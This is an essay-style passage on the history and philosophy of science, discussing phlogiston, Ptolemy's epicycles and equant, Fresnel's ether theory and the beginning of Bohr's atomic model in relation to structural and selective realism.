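Lavoisier had introduced his rival theory in 1777 as a hypothesis. He described systems in physical science as approximate methods that people correct as they find them false. His central claim was that a burning or rusting body takes in oxygen, which accounts for the extra weight. After Cavendish's experiment, he added that water is a compound of oxygen and hydrogen, and could then explain Priestley's experiment with lead.

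In 1785 Lavoisier publicly demonstrated the composition of water by passing steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron. The iron kept the oxygen, and hydrogen came out at the other end. According to Kusch, Lavoisier claimed that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The modern figures are 0.888 and 0.112. His value for hydrogen was about 17% too high, despite its eight decimal places, but he was right that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

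Lavoisier wrongly believed that oxygen makes acids acidic, and chose its name to mean "acid-former". He therefore expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid. He looked for one in 1777 and again in 1781–82, and overlooked the water that formed. Muriatic acid (hydrochloric acid) remained a problem for his theory because nobody could extract oxygen from it. He was confident that somebody would, and listed the "muriatic radical", which would supposedly remain without the oxygen, among the elements. Humphry Davy later argued that the acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine.

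Caloric was on the list of elements too, and Lavoisier needed it to explain fire. He thought oxygen gas consists of an oxygen base combined with caloric, and that a fire is hot because the gas gives up its caloric as the base joins the fuel. But gunpowder burns well without oxygen gas, since the oxygen is already in the solid powder. Charcoal also burns very hot, even though it produces a gas, which should keep plenty of caloric.

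Chemists choosing between the theories around 1790 therefore faced serious errors in both. Most of those in France chose Lavoisier's. Kusch cites the historian Carleton Perrin's count that 45 French authors had accepted the core of Lavoisier's system by 1789, 24 more accepted it during the 1790s, and 6 kept resisting. Chang stresses the dissenters outside France, and thinks phlogiston remained abandoned mainly because chemists were coming to treat substances as combinations of stable, weighable building blocks. They had originally conceived of phlogiston as a principle that gives bodies their character, rather than as a building block of this kind.

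### Was phlogiston theory partly true?

The philosopher James Ladyman (2009) argues in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism* that phlogiston theory described some of the causal or lawlike structure of the world correctly. This fits structural realism, the view that relations survive a change of theory better than accounts of what things are. Priestley's measurements also support Ladyman's claim, since even some of the quantities were nearly right. But the theory got one important relation wrong, because it took a metal to be its calx plus phlogiston, when a metal is its calx minus oxygen. Replacing "gains phlogiston" with "loses oxygen" throughout preserves the pattern of reactions but turns a gain of material into a loss, which a balance can detect. Ladyman's case is therefore good for the theory's pairing of a process with its inverse, but rather weaker for its account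 of composition.

Philip Kitcher considers what a word refers to each time it is used. When Priestley wrote about breathing "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to a gas in his laboratory, which was oxygen, and much of what he said about it was true. When he used the same phrase to mean air that had lost its phlogiston, it referred to nothing. This lets Kitcher credit Priestley with real discoveries without saying that phlogiston exists.

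Chang goes further. According to Chemistry World's summary of his 2012 book *Is Water H2O?*, he argues that chemists rejected phlogiston prematurely and then in effect brought it back under other names. The claim has some basis, since a metal gives up electrons when it oxidises and a fuel has energy to lose. Chang suggests that a surviving phlogiston theory would have sped up research on electrons and energy. Kusch objects that the people who connected phlogiston with electricity disagreed about both, and that Cavendish and Kirwan identified phlogiston with things one could weigh. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the connection, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, argues that dropping phlogiston was rational and that keeping it would have been too, but that the benefits Chang expects were unlikely.

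All of these readings rely on hindsight. Doppelt (2012), in *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success*, argues that the structural account has to assume that today's theory of oxidation and reduction is true, and that this theory then explains the success of phlogiston chemistry better than structural realism does. Kitcher likewise needs to know about oxygen before he can sort Priestley's uses of the word. Historians may use whatever is now known, so the readings can still work as history, but their reliance on hindsight makes them much less useful as advice to a chemist in 1783. Priestley was very sure of the part that turned out to be false, writing that he "could not hesitate to conclude" that the inflammable air had gone whole into the lead.

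Lavoisier did better that same year, at least with Stahl's theory. In his paper attacking it, he credited Stahl with two discoveries that he called "eternal truths, independent of any system and of any hypothesis". The first was that the calcination of metals is a true combustion, and the second was that the capacity to burn can pass from one body to another. Chemists still accept the first, and they accept the second as a description of what happens when charcoal reduces a calx. Both describe what people saw when they heated things together, without specifying what moves between them. But Lavoisier already had a rival theory to judge Stahl's by, and he was less discerning about his own. He began the paper by deducing all his explanations from a single principle, that oxygen gas is a base combined with the matter of heat.

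## Epicycles: planets on circles upon circles

Phlogiston theory lasted less than a century, but Claudius Ptolemy's astronomy lasted about fourteen centuries. Ptolemy wrote his main book, the *Almagest*, in Alexandria around AD 150. In it, the Sun, Moon and planets move around a stationary Earth. The planets do not orbit the Earth, but astronomers could still use the book to calculate where each would appear in the sky on any date.

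Any theory of planetary motion has to explain why planets sometimes go backwards. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it stops, moves westward for two months or more, and then turns east again. Astronomers call this *retrograde motion*.

### Deferent, epicycle and equant

Greek astronomers before Ptolemy explained retrograde motion with two circles. The planet moves on a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels around a large circle, the *deferent*. Both motions go the same way round, but when the planet is nearest the Earth, its motion on the epicycle carries it backwards faster than the motion along the deferent carries it forwards.

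If the Earth is at the centre of the deferent, all the backward loops have the same size and spacing, but the real loops vary. Astronomers therefore moved the centre of the deferent some way from the Earth, which put the loops in the right places but gave them the wrong widths. Ptolemy solved this by adding a third point, the *equant*, which is as far from the centre as the Earth is but on the opposite side. Seen from the equant, the centre of the epicycle moves through equal angles in equal times. Its speed along the deferent therefore varies, and is greatest where the deferent comes closest to the Earth.

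Linton's *The Ptolemaic universe* gives Ptolemy's measurements for Mars. If the deferent has a radius of 60, the epicycle has a radius of 39.5, and the Earth and the equant are each 6 from the deferent's centre. Ptolemy never explained how he came up with the equant.

### Why two circles work

Leave out the equant for now and put the Earth at the centre. The position of Mars is then the sum of two rotating arrows, one from the Earth to the centre of the epicycle and one from there to Mars:

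x = 60 cos a + 39.5 cos b

y = 60 sin a + 39.5 sin b

The angle a goes through a full turn in 687 days and the angle b in one year.

In reality the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun. To find where Mars is as seen from the Earth, we subtract the Earth's position from that of Mars. Subtracting an arrow is the same as adding the reversed arrow, so

Earth to Mars = (Sun to Mars) − (Sun to Earth) = (Sun to Mars) + (Earth to Sun).

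If the orbits are circles, the arrow from the Sun to Mars has a fixed length and turns once in 687 days. The arrow from the Earth to the Sun also has a fixed length and turns once a year. These are Ptolemy's two arrows, so his deferent for Mars is really the orbit of Mars, and his epicycle is the Earth's orbit.

The sum also gives about the right speed for the backward motion. When Mars is opposite the Sun, the two arrows point in opposite directions, so Mars is 60 − 39.5 = 20.5 units away. The deferent carries it forward at 2π × 60/687 = 0.55 units a day, and the epicycle carries it back at 2π × 39.5/365.25 = 0.68 units a day. Seen from 20.5 units away, the difference is a westward motion of about 0.37° a day, close to what observers see.

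The two arrows swap roles for Venus because its orbit is smaller than the Earth's. The long arrow runs from the Earth to the Sun, and the short one runs from the Sun to Venus. This is why the centre of Venus's epicycle always lies in the direction of the Sun in Ptolemy's model.

### The distances in the model

One of the two circles is always the Earth's orbit, so the ratio of their radii gives the planet's distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn we divide the deferent's radius by the epicycle's, and for Mercury and Venus we do the reverse.

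| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (deferent = 60) | Distance from the Sun it implies (Earth = 1) | Modern distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22.5 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 43.17 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mars | 39.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 5.22 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 6.53 | 9.18 | 9.54 |

Ptolemy did not know that his model contained these distances. He fitted each planet separately, using only its direction in the sky, and doubling the size of both of a planet's circles would leave every direction unchanged. The *Almagest* therefore does not say whether Mars is two or twenty times as far away as the Sun.

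Ptolemy worked out distances in his later *Planetary Hypotheses* by assuming that each planet moves within its own thick shell and that the shells fit inside each other with no gaps. According to Linton, this put Mars between 1,260 and 8,820 Earth radii away and the Sun between 1,160 and 1,260. The middle of Mars's range is about 4.2 times as far away as the middle of the Sun's, but his own circles, read correctly, give a ratio of 1.52.

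In the *Almagest*, the epicycle arms of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always stay parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun, and the epicycles of Mercury and Venus always follow the Sun. In Ptolemy's theory, these five links to the Sun are coincidences. Nicolaus Copernicus explained them in his 1543 book on the Sun-centred system by saying that the Earth moves. He praised his system for its "harmonious linkage" between the planets' motions and the sizes of their orbits (translation quoted in Owen Gingerich, *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus*, 1974). Astronomers could therefore get the right distances from Ptolemy's numbers, but only after giving up his central assumption that the Earth stands still.

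### The equant and Kepler's law of areas

Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move on ellipses. An ellipse has two *foci*, which are points on its long axis at equal distances from the centre. The Sun is at one focus, and the other is empty. Under Kepler's law of areas, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. The *eccentricity*, ε, is the distance from the centre to a focus divided by half the length of the long axis. It is 0 for a circle and 0.0934 for the orbit of Mars.

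Ptolemy's equant corresponds to the empty focus. Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, show why a planet seems to move almost evenly from there. Call its distance from the Sun s and its distance from the empty focus r. By the law of areas, its angular speed around the Sun is a constant divided by s². An ellipse also has the property that the planet's path makes the same angle with the lines to both foci. Its sideways speed is therefore the same as seen from either, and its angular speed around the empty focus is s/r times its angular speed around the Sun. Multiplying the two gives

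angular speed around the empty focus = constant / (r × s).

The distances r and s from a planet to the two foci of its elliptical orbit always have the same sum. If half the length of the ellipse is 1, the distances are 1 + x and 1 − x, and their product is 1 − x², where x is never larger than the eccentricity ε. For Mars, the product varies by less than 1%, and so does the planet's angular speed around the empty focus, while its angular speed around the Sun varies by about 45%.

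We can also compare the directions that the two theories give. Let M be an angle that grows steadily with time, starting from the planet's closest approach. If we ignore terms in ε³ and beyond, the planet's direction is

Ptolemy: M + 2ε sin M + ε² sin 2M

Kepler: M + 2ε sin M + 1.25 ε² sin 2M.

The theories agree exactly on the term in ε, so astronomers call the equant correct to first order in eccentricity. They differ by at most a quarter of ε², which for Mars is about 7.5 arcminutes, or an eighth of a degree. Ptolemy's value for the eccentricity of Mars, 6/60 = 0.1, was also nearly right.

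Lyra (2020), in *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law*, calculated how much the equant helps. A model in which Mars moves evenly around a circle centred on the Sun puts Mars up to 30° from its true place in our sky. Moving the centre of the circle reduces the largest error to 15°, and adding an equant reduces it to half a degree. This is larger than the 7.5 arcminute error seen from the Sun because Mars can come much closer to the Earth than to the Sun, which magnifies the error.

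Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations from the late sixteenth century, which were accurate to one or two arcminutes, and found that the equant was wrong by 8 arcminutes for Mars. Astronomers in antiquity could not have noticed so small an error. Kepler tried keeping the circle and moving the equant, which gave the right directions but the wrong distances from the Sun. Correcting the distances made the directions wrong.

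Kepler was lucky to have Mars. Lyra finds that the equant's errors for Venus, Jupiter and Saturn are less than 2 arcminutes, too small to show up in Tycho's data, while Mercury stays too close to the Sun to observe well. *Had the planet mars not existed* (2009) suggests that without Mars, the equant would have remained the standard model for some time.

### Enough circles can fit almost anything

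Ptolemy's circles worked because they matched real orbits, but circles can also fit motions unrelated to circles. Norwood Russell Hanson (1960), in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, showed this by letting each epicycle carry another. With n circles, the planet's position is the sum of n rotating arrows, each with its own length, speed and starting angle. If the speeds are whole-number multiples of one basic speed, the sum is a *Fourier series*, which builds a repeating pattern from simple waves. Hanson used a standard theorem about these series to prove that a finite number of epicycles can follow any continuous closed path of finite length as closely as we like.

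A planet could even move in a square. A deferent of radius 1 with an epicycle of radius 1/9 that turns backwards three times as fast gives a square with rounded corners. Adding a circle of radius 1/25 that turns forwards five times as fast as the deferent sharpens the corners, and further circles sharpen them more.

A good fit is weak evidence for epicycles if we can add as many as we need. If Mars had moved in a square, a patient astronomer could have fitted that too, and the fit would not have shown that epicycles are real. Whewell thought the true and lasting part of the ancient theory was its way of breaking up the planets' motions into circular ones, and pointed out that the astronomers of his own day still did this with sines and cosines. The method did survive, but as mathematics, and because it works for nearly any repeating motion, we learn very little about planets from it.

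This objection applies much less to Ptolemy's own models. He used one epicycle and one equant for most planets, and set their sizes from a small number of observations. Whewell rightly credited the ancient astronomers with deducing, from a few observations, results that agreed with many others, however distant in time. Ptolemy's model of Mars could not have fit a square orbit. No record of the planets' positions could refute the more general claim that they move on some combination of circles.

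Gingerich's work contradicts the popular story that astronomers kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system until it was about to collapse. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard planetary tables of the late Middle Ages, and found that they used Ptolemy's simple scheme with only two or three small changes to the numbers. He then used the tables to calculate 300 years of daily positions and compared these with the best almanacs of the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries. The comparison showed that the almanac makers had used the same simple scheme.

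Gingerich traces the story to a remark by Copernicus, who ended an early sketch of his theory by saying that 34 circles were enough for the whole universe. Nineteenth-century writers imagined that the older system needed far more. Some astronomers did put one epicycle on another, including Ibn al-Shatir in fourteenth-century Damascus and Copernicus himself. But they did it to get rid of the equant, which broke the rule that heavenly motions must be uniform and circular. The change hardly affected the fit to observations, and Gingerich found that Copernicus's predictions were barely better than the old ones.

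According to *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985), the Copernican models could have matched even Tycho's observations with fairly simple additions, such as one or two more epicycles. Kepler's ellipse was therefore not the only way to remove the 8-arcminute error.

### The Moon's apparent size

Ptolemy's model of the Moon gives good directions but badly wrong distances. Hipparchus's earlier model, which had a single epicycle, worked at new and full moon. Ptolemy found that at half moon the Moon could be further ahead of or behind its average position than that model allowed. We now know that the Sun's gravity causes this.

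Ptolemy explained the Moon's larger shift at half moon by bringing the epicycle closer to the Earth, so that it would look bigger. In his units, the epicycle has a radius of 5.25, and its centre is 60 from the Earth at new and full moon but only 39.4 at half moon. Seen from the Earth, the epicycle can therefore shift the Moon by up to 5.0° at new and full moon and up to 7.7° at half moon. These corrections to the Moon's direction were about right.

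But if the Moon came this close, it would look much bigger. An average half moon would be about one and a half times as wide as an average full moon. The distance would range from 65.25 (60 + 5.25) down to 34.1 (39.4 − 5.25), so the Moon's apparent width would change by a factor of 1.9. It actually changes by only about 14%, as Linton notes, and anyone who looks at the Moon regularly can see that its width doesn't nearly double.

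In the *Planetary Hypotheses*, Ptolemy treated the distances in his model as real. He put the Moon between 33 and 64 Earth radii away and built the other shells outward from there. This makes it hard to defend him by saying that he meant the model only as a device for calculating directions.

In Ptolemy's models, the epicycle of Mars corresponds to a real orbit, while the changing distance of the Moon's epicycle was a trick to get the angles right. The two models look equally good if we judge them only by the directions they were built to give. An observer could have exposed the trick by measuring the Moon's apparent width, which Ptolemy had not used to fit the model.

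### Did Ptolemy predict anything new?

The no-miracles argument is most persuasive when a theory makes a *novel prediction*, which is a correct prediction about something that nobody used to build the theory. In *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, Carman and Díez (2015) argue that Ptolemy's theory made several, and that these came from assumptions that later theories did not keep even approximately. If Carman and Díez are right, this is a serious problem for selective realists, who expect later theories to keep the assumptions that produced novel predictions.

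*Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (Díez, Recio and Carman, 2022) develops one of these examples, the brightness of Mars. If we ignore speed, the backward loops look the same whichever way Mars goes around its epicycle. Ptolemy used the observed changes in speed to choose the direction. His choice puts Mars closest to the Earth in the middle of its backward motion, so it should be brightest then, and it is.

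The model also implies that Mars is brighter in some of these loops than in others. Its distance from the Earth when it is opposite the Sun ranges from 60 − 6 − 39.5 = 14.5 to 60 + 6 − 39.5 = 26.5, a ratio of 1.83. The modern figures are about 0.37 and 0.68 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a ratio of 1.84. The two ratios agree closely even though Ptolemy fitted the model only to Mars's direction in the sky.

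Mars is nearly five times as bright at its closest oppositions as at its most distant ones, partly because at the closest ones it is also nearer the Sun, and the difference is easy to see. Díez and colleagues are therefore mistaken in thinking that this second prediction must have been novel because the naked eye cannot see the difference. Whether it was novel depends on the historical evidence about how Ptolemy built his model. Carman and Díez argue from this evidence that he did not use the brightening of Mars during its loops.

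A realist might reply that Ptolemy's theory was only a calculating device, so its success needs no explanation in terms of truth. Díez and colleagues answer that Ptolemy thought his circles were real, and that it wouldn't matter if he hadn't, because the no-miracles argument is based on a theory's success, not its author's beliefs. This seems right.

The more promising reply is that something true did survive. Díez and colleagues look for it by dividing the change from Ptolemy to Kepler into small steps. Replacing circles with ellipses, and the equant with the law of areas, changes the predictions slightly, and they accept that the new versions roughly preserve the old ones. The problem is two other steps that change no predictions. One makes Mars circle the Sun instead of an empty point, and the other makes the Earth move instead of the Sun. After these steps, the number that described the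 motion of Mars on its epicycle describes the motion of the Earth. Díez and colleagues do not think that a structure survives if its numbers now describe different things.

They also consider the suggestion that what survived was the relative positions of the Earth and the planets. They reject it because they think the observations already imply these positions. Any later theory that fitted the same observations would then have to keep them, so their survival would not be evidence for or against realism.

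This argument fails because observing a planet's direction does not tell us its distance. Ptolemy's model of the Moon, for example, predicts its direction well but gets its distance badly wrong. The brightness of Mars depends on how its distance from the Earth changes. Ptolemy and Kepler nearly agree on that change, since both treat the line from the Earth to Mars as the sum of the same two rotating arrows. So a selective realist can say that this sum produced the prediction of Mars's brightness and that Kepler kept the sum.

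But a realist who takes this way out gives up a lot. The sum is the same whether the second arrow stands for an epicycle or the Earth's own motion, so someone in 1500 who believed only the part of Ptolemy's theory that produced its success would have had no opinion on whether the Earth moves.

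## The ether: light as a wave in an elastic medium

Nineteenth-century physicists also kept a set of equations for light while changing what the equations stood for. Worrall used them as his main example when he proposed structural realism.

In 1800 most physicists thought light was a stream of particles. Over the following decades the French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel did more than anyone to persuade them that it is a wave. Sound is a disturbance of the air, so physicists assumed light must also be a disturbance of something, which they called the *ether*. It had to fill all of space, because light reaches us from the stars.

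Fresnel first thought of the ether as a fluid. Waves inside a fluid are *longitudinal*, which means the material moves back and forth along the direction of travel. But light can be polarised. For example, light that has passed through one polarising filter cannot get through a second turned at a right angle to it. This makes sense only if light waves are *transverse*, vibrating across their direction of travel. *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Janssen and Stachel, 2004) explains that the ether therefore had to be an elastic solid, since a fluid does not spring back when its layers slide sideways. It also had to be very rigid to carry waves so fast, yet let the planets move through it freely.

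### The bright spot

Fresnel treated each point on an advancing wave as the source of small new waves. To find the brightness at any place, he added up the small waves arriving there. Two crests that arrive together reinforce each other, while a crest and a trough cancel.

Fresnel entered this theory in a competition that the French Academy of Sciences held in 1818. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. He showed that Fresnel's theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which he thought absurd.

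To see why, divide the wave into rings around the line through the disc's centre, so that light from each ring travels half a wavelength further than light from the ring inside it. Neighbouring rings then nearly cancel. If their contributions are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, which shrink slowly, the total without a disc is

a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + … ≈ a₁/2.

A disc that covers the first two rings leaves a₃ − a₄ + …, or about a₃/2. Without the disc, the sum is about a₁/2. Since a₃ is almost as large as a₁, the centre of the shadow should be about as bright as if the disc were not there.

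François Arago, another of the judges, did the experiment with a metal disc 2 mm across and saw the spot. Fresnel won the prize. Astronomers had reported such a spot a century earlier, but Fresnel had not used it to build his theory, so the spot counts as a novel prediction.

The bright spot is good evidence that light behaves as a wave, but weak evidence for an ether. The calculation assumes only that waves add and cancel, and doesn't depend on what they are waves of, or even on whether they are transverse. Physicists have since produced the same spot with a beam of molecules, which needs no medium.

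### Reflection from glass

Fresnel's formulas for reflection depend more on the ether. Suppose that light in air meets a glass surface head-on. Let the incoming vibration have size 1, the reflected one size a and the transmitted one size b. Fresnel assumed that the ether moves together on both sides of the surface, which gives

1 + a = b.

He also assumed that no energy disappears. The energy that a wave carries each second is proportional to the ether's density, the wave's speed and the square of the vibration. Light travels n times more slowly in glass than in air, where n is the glass's *refractive index*. If the ether is equally stiff everywhere, this means that it is n² times as dense in glass. The density and the speed together contribute a factor of n² × 1/n = n, so

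1 = a² + n b².

Moving a² to the left and dividing by the first equation gives 1 − a = n b. The solution is

a = (1 − n)/(1 + n), b = 2/(1 + n).

Ordinary glass has a refractive index of about 1.5, so a = −0.2 and b = 0.8. The minus sign means the reflected vibration is reversed. The glass reflects a² = 0.04, or 4%, of the energy and transmits 1.5 × 0.8² = 0.96, or 96%. A window pane has two surfaces, so it reflects about 8%, as Fresnel's formula implies.

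In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the 1860s, light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. When light arrives head-on, each field must have the same strength on both sides of the surface. For the electric field, this gives 1 + a = b. The ratio of the magnetic field to the electric field is n times as large in glass as outside it, and the magnetic field flips relative to the electric field in the reflected wave, so the magnetic condition is 1 − a = n b. These are Fresnel's two equations, with the electric field in place of the ether's motion.

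An elastic solid carries longitudinal waves as well as transverse ones, which is why an earthquake sends out both. When a transverse wave hits a boundary at an angle, some of its energy usually turns into a longitudinal wave. If the ether were an elastic solid, light hitting glass at an angle should lose energy in the same way, but nobody ever found the longitudinal waves or any such loss.

Fresnel avoided the problem by matching only the ether's motion parallel to the surface. In a real solid the perpendicular motion must match too, or gaps would open up. His formulas for light striking the surface at an angle are correct, but they do not follow from the mechanics of an elastic solid. In the 1830s George Green worked out the mechanics properly, and his formula predicted noticeable reflection at an angle where polarised light is barely reflected.

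At about the same time, the Irish mathematician James MacCullagh got the right reflection laws from an ether that, unlike any ordinary solid, resists only twisting. Darrigol (2010), in *James MacCullagh's ether*, credits him with finding the structure that optics later shared with Maxwell's theory by giving up mechanical models. MacCullagh's success supports Worrall, but it also means that the surviving structure was not quite that of Fresnel's solid.

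### Light in moving water

In 1810 Arago tested whether a prism bends starlight differently when the Earth moves towards a star than when it moves away. He found no difference, and later asked Fresnel whether the wave theory could explain this. Fresnel replied in 1818 that moving glass must carry light along with it, at a fraction of the glass's speed.

He derived the fraction from the ether's density. He assumed that the ether in glass is n² times as dense as the ether outside, and that moving glass carries only the excess along while the rest stays still. The excess is (n² − 1)/n² of the ether in the glass, so that ether moves on average at 1 − 1/n² times the speed of the glass and carries the light with it. This fraction is Fresnel's *drag coefficient*. For water, with n = 1.333, it is 0.44.

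Hippolyte Fizeau tested the coefficient in 1851. He split a beam of light, sent one half in the direction of flowing water and the other half against it, and recombined them to form a pattern of bright and dark stripes. With the water moving at about 7 m/s, the pattern shifted by 0.23 of a stripe. Fresnel's coefficient predicted 0.20, and water that carried all its ether along would have given 0.46. In 1886 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment more accurately and measured a coefficient of 0.434 ± 0.02.

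Relativity gives the same coefficient without an ether. Light moves through still water at c/n, where c is its speed in empty space. If the water itself moves at speed v, Einstein's rule for adding velocities gives the light's speed as

(c/n + v) / (1 + v/(nc)).

When v is much smaller than c, dividing by 1 + v/(nc) is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − v/(nc). If we drop the terms in v², the speed is

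c/n + v − v/n² = c/n + (1 − 1/n²)v.

In Fizeau's experiment, the terms we dropped amount to about a ten-millionth of a metre per second.

Fresnel got this right from an ether that does not exist, but Janssen and Stachel also derive the coefficient from a telescope. A telescope moving sideways at speed v must tilt by a small angle, v/c, to catch light from a star overhead, much as someone walking through rain tilts an umbrella forwards. If the tube is filled with glass, refraction reduces the angle between the ray and the tube to v/(nc), and the light slows to c/n. The light then drifts sideways at v/n², while the eyepiece moves sideways at v. To reach the eyepiece, the light needs an extra sideways speed of v − v/n², which is exactly what Fresnel's coefficient provides.

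The coefficient follows from the assumption that filling the telescope with water makes no difference to its tilt, which George Airy later confirmed by experiment. Relativity keeps that assumption, to this degree of accuracy, as part of a more general principle that no experiment can detect steady motion through empty space. Fresnel already knew from Arago's result that the Earth's motion had no detectable effect on refraction, and his idea of excess ether was one way to reach the fraction that any wave theory would need.

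The strongest evidence against this story came more than fifty years later, in the early 1870s, when Wilhelm Veltmann showed that the coefficient has a different value for each colour, set by that colour's refractive index. Éleuthère Mascart found the same for crystals such as calcite, which split light into two rays with different indices. Calcite's indices are 1.66 and 1.49, so the same piece would have to carry its ether at both 0.64 and 0.55 of its own speed at once.

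According to Janssen and Stachel, physicists came to trust the coefficient more and the dragging of ether less. Veltmann, Mascart and others used the formula but explicitly declined to endorse Fresnel's mechanism. In 1892 Hendrik Lorentz derived the formula from the interaction between light and matter, with an ether that matter does not drag at all. These physicists separated the lasting result from its false explanation decades before relativity, because the experiments confirmed the formula for every colour and no single motion of the ether could match all the colours.

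### The missing ether wind

If the ether stands still, an ether wind should blow through every laboratory at about the Earth's orbital speed, 30 km/s. Fresnel's coefficient cancels effects proportional to v/c, which is one part in 10,000, but leaves those proportional to v²/c², which is one part in 100 million. Maxwell thought these remaining effects were too small to measure on Earth.

Michelson measured them by sending light back and forth along two arms of equal length L, at right angles to each other. If one arm points along the wind, the two round trips take

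along the wind: L/(c + v) + L/(c − v) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/c²)

across the wind: 2L/√(c² − v²) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/2c²).

The light in the first arm should arrive slightly later. Turning the apparatus by 90° swaps the arms, which should shift the stripes by 2Lv²/(λc²) times their spacing, where λ is the wavelength. In 1887 Michelson and Morley used mirrors to give each arm an effective length of about 11 metres. With a wavelength of 550 nanometres, the stripes should have shifted by 0.4 of their spacing. They thought they could detect a shift of 0.01 of the spacing, and saw none larger than that.

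This result left both main ether theories hard to defend. George Gabriel Stokes had proposed in the 1840s that the Earth drags the nearby ether along, so that there is no wind at the surface. But then telescopes should not need to tilt, and Lorentz had shown in 1886 that Stokes's explanation for the tilt relied on contradictory assumptions.

The experiment did not refute the ether outright. George Francis FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink slightly along their direction of motion, which would cancel the expected shift. The Earth's diameter would need to shrink by only about 6 cm. Lorentz later had to assume that masses, forces and clock rates also change with motion through the ether. By then the ether had a definite state of rest that no experiment could reveal. Einstein's 1905 theory made the same predictions without an ether.

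### Worrall's example

Worrall argued that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. He wrote that the continuity between Fresnel and Maxwell is "one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, 2007).

The reflection formulas fit this description very well, but Worrall's history needs correcting. Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, argues that Maxwell and his followers believed in the ether until at least 1905. The change from Fresnel to Maxwell therefore replaced one ether with another. The equations also survived the real test, when physicists gave up the ether altogether. Wright adds that the formulas hold only in particular circumstances, so a realist should not treat them as laws without exceptions.

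The drag coefficient survived only as an approximation for speeds well below the speed of light. Structural realists can accept this. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, note that few equations survive a change of theory as neatly as Fresnel's, and that Worrall is satisfied if the old equations are a limiting case of the new ones.

Structural realists have a harder time explaining away the mathematics that physicists dropped. The equations of an elastic solid have solutions for both longitudinal and transverse waves, and both are equally part of the equations' structure. A structural realist can reply that the longitudinal solutions never led to a successful prediction. But Fresnel derived a successful prediction from the ratio of ether densities, and physicists dropped that ratio too. The best defence is to argue, as selective realists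 do, that the assumption was dispensable because Fresnel could have derived the coefficient from the telescope instead.

### Can structure be separated from nature?

Psillos objects that nobody can cleanly separate a thing's structure from its nature. To say what something is, scientists describe its properties and the laws it obeys, so anyone who knows the equations for light knows part of its nature. He also argues that equations yield no predictions until somebody says what their symbols mean, and that Fresnel's derivation relied on more than equations, including the conservation of energy, which Maxwell kept.

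Frigg and Votsis answer that structural realists do interpret the symbols for things we can observe, such as the brightness of the reflected light, and that some structural realists count the conservation of energy as structure. The first answer works, but the second concedes a lot to Psillos. The derivation above requires light to carry energy in proportion to the square of the vibration's amplitude. If that is structure, then "structure" includes much of what an ordinary realist would call the nature of light.

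Psillos holds that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Both fill space and carry light, but Fresnel's ether was a solid with a definite state of rest, while the field isn't a solid and has no state of rest. Laudan complained that this account makes it too easy for a term to refer, since almost any term that scientists introduced to explain something would refer to whatever really caused it.

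Structural realists who try to avoid Psillos's objection by believing only in bare structure face another objection, which the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Suppose all we know about three unobservable things is that some relation puts them in order. The same is true of any three things. For example, the pairs (spoon, Moon), (Moon, cat) and (spoon, cat) are a relation in the mathematical sense, and they put a spoon, the Moon and a cat in order. So all we know about the unobservable things is that there are at least three of them.

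The same problem affects Ramsey sentences, the "there is something that…" versions of theories. Such a sentence is true as long as the theory fits everything we observe and the right number of unobservable things exist. For Fresnel's theory, it would amount to little more than the claim that light reflects as his formulas predict. Someone who thought the formulas were only a convenient summary of measurements could agree with that.

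Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Pierre Cruse would keep ordinary words for relations that apply to both visible and invisible things, such as "larger than", but Peter Ainsworth proved that a similar result still holds for the remaining relations. David Lewis's idea of natural relations would exclude arbitrary lists like the one above, although scientists' views about which relations are natural may also change. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi would add statements about what must happen under physical law. This seems the most promising for Fresnel's case, because his formulas, unlike an arbitrary list of pairs, imply what would happen if the light were brighter or the glass denser. But Frigg and Votsis point out that Melia and Saatsi do not make clear how to justify the extra vocabulary.

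Saatsi (2005) also developed an alternative to structural realism from the same change of theory. He proposes believing in the properties that produced a theory's success, which quite different things could have. The reflection formula requires a vibration that matches across the surface and carries energy in proportion to the square of its amplitude. A moving solid could vibrate this way, and so can an electric field. Saatsi's proposal explains why Fresnel's formula worked. It also avoids Newman's problem, because it makes a definite claim about light.

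## Bohr's atom: electrons on fixed orbits

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom circle its nucleus on a few fixed orbits. Like the ether theory, which physicists gave up after 1905, his theory was false but produced very accurate numbers. By 1926 physicists had replaced the orbits with quantum mechanics, in which an electron has no definite path.

Bohr started from Ernest Rutherford's atom, which has a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus surrounded by electrons. According to the ordinary laws of electricity, a circling electron gives off light and loses energy, so it should quickly spiral into the nucleus. Those laws also could not explain why atoms have a particular size, because we cannot calculate a length from the charges and masses alone. Bohr pointed out that we can if we add Planck's constant, h, which Max Planck had introduced to explain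 the light from hot bodies.

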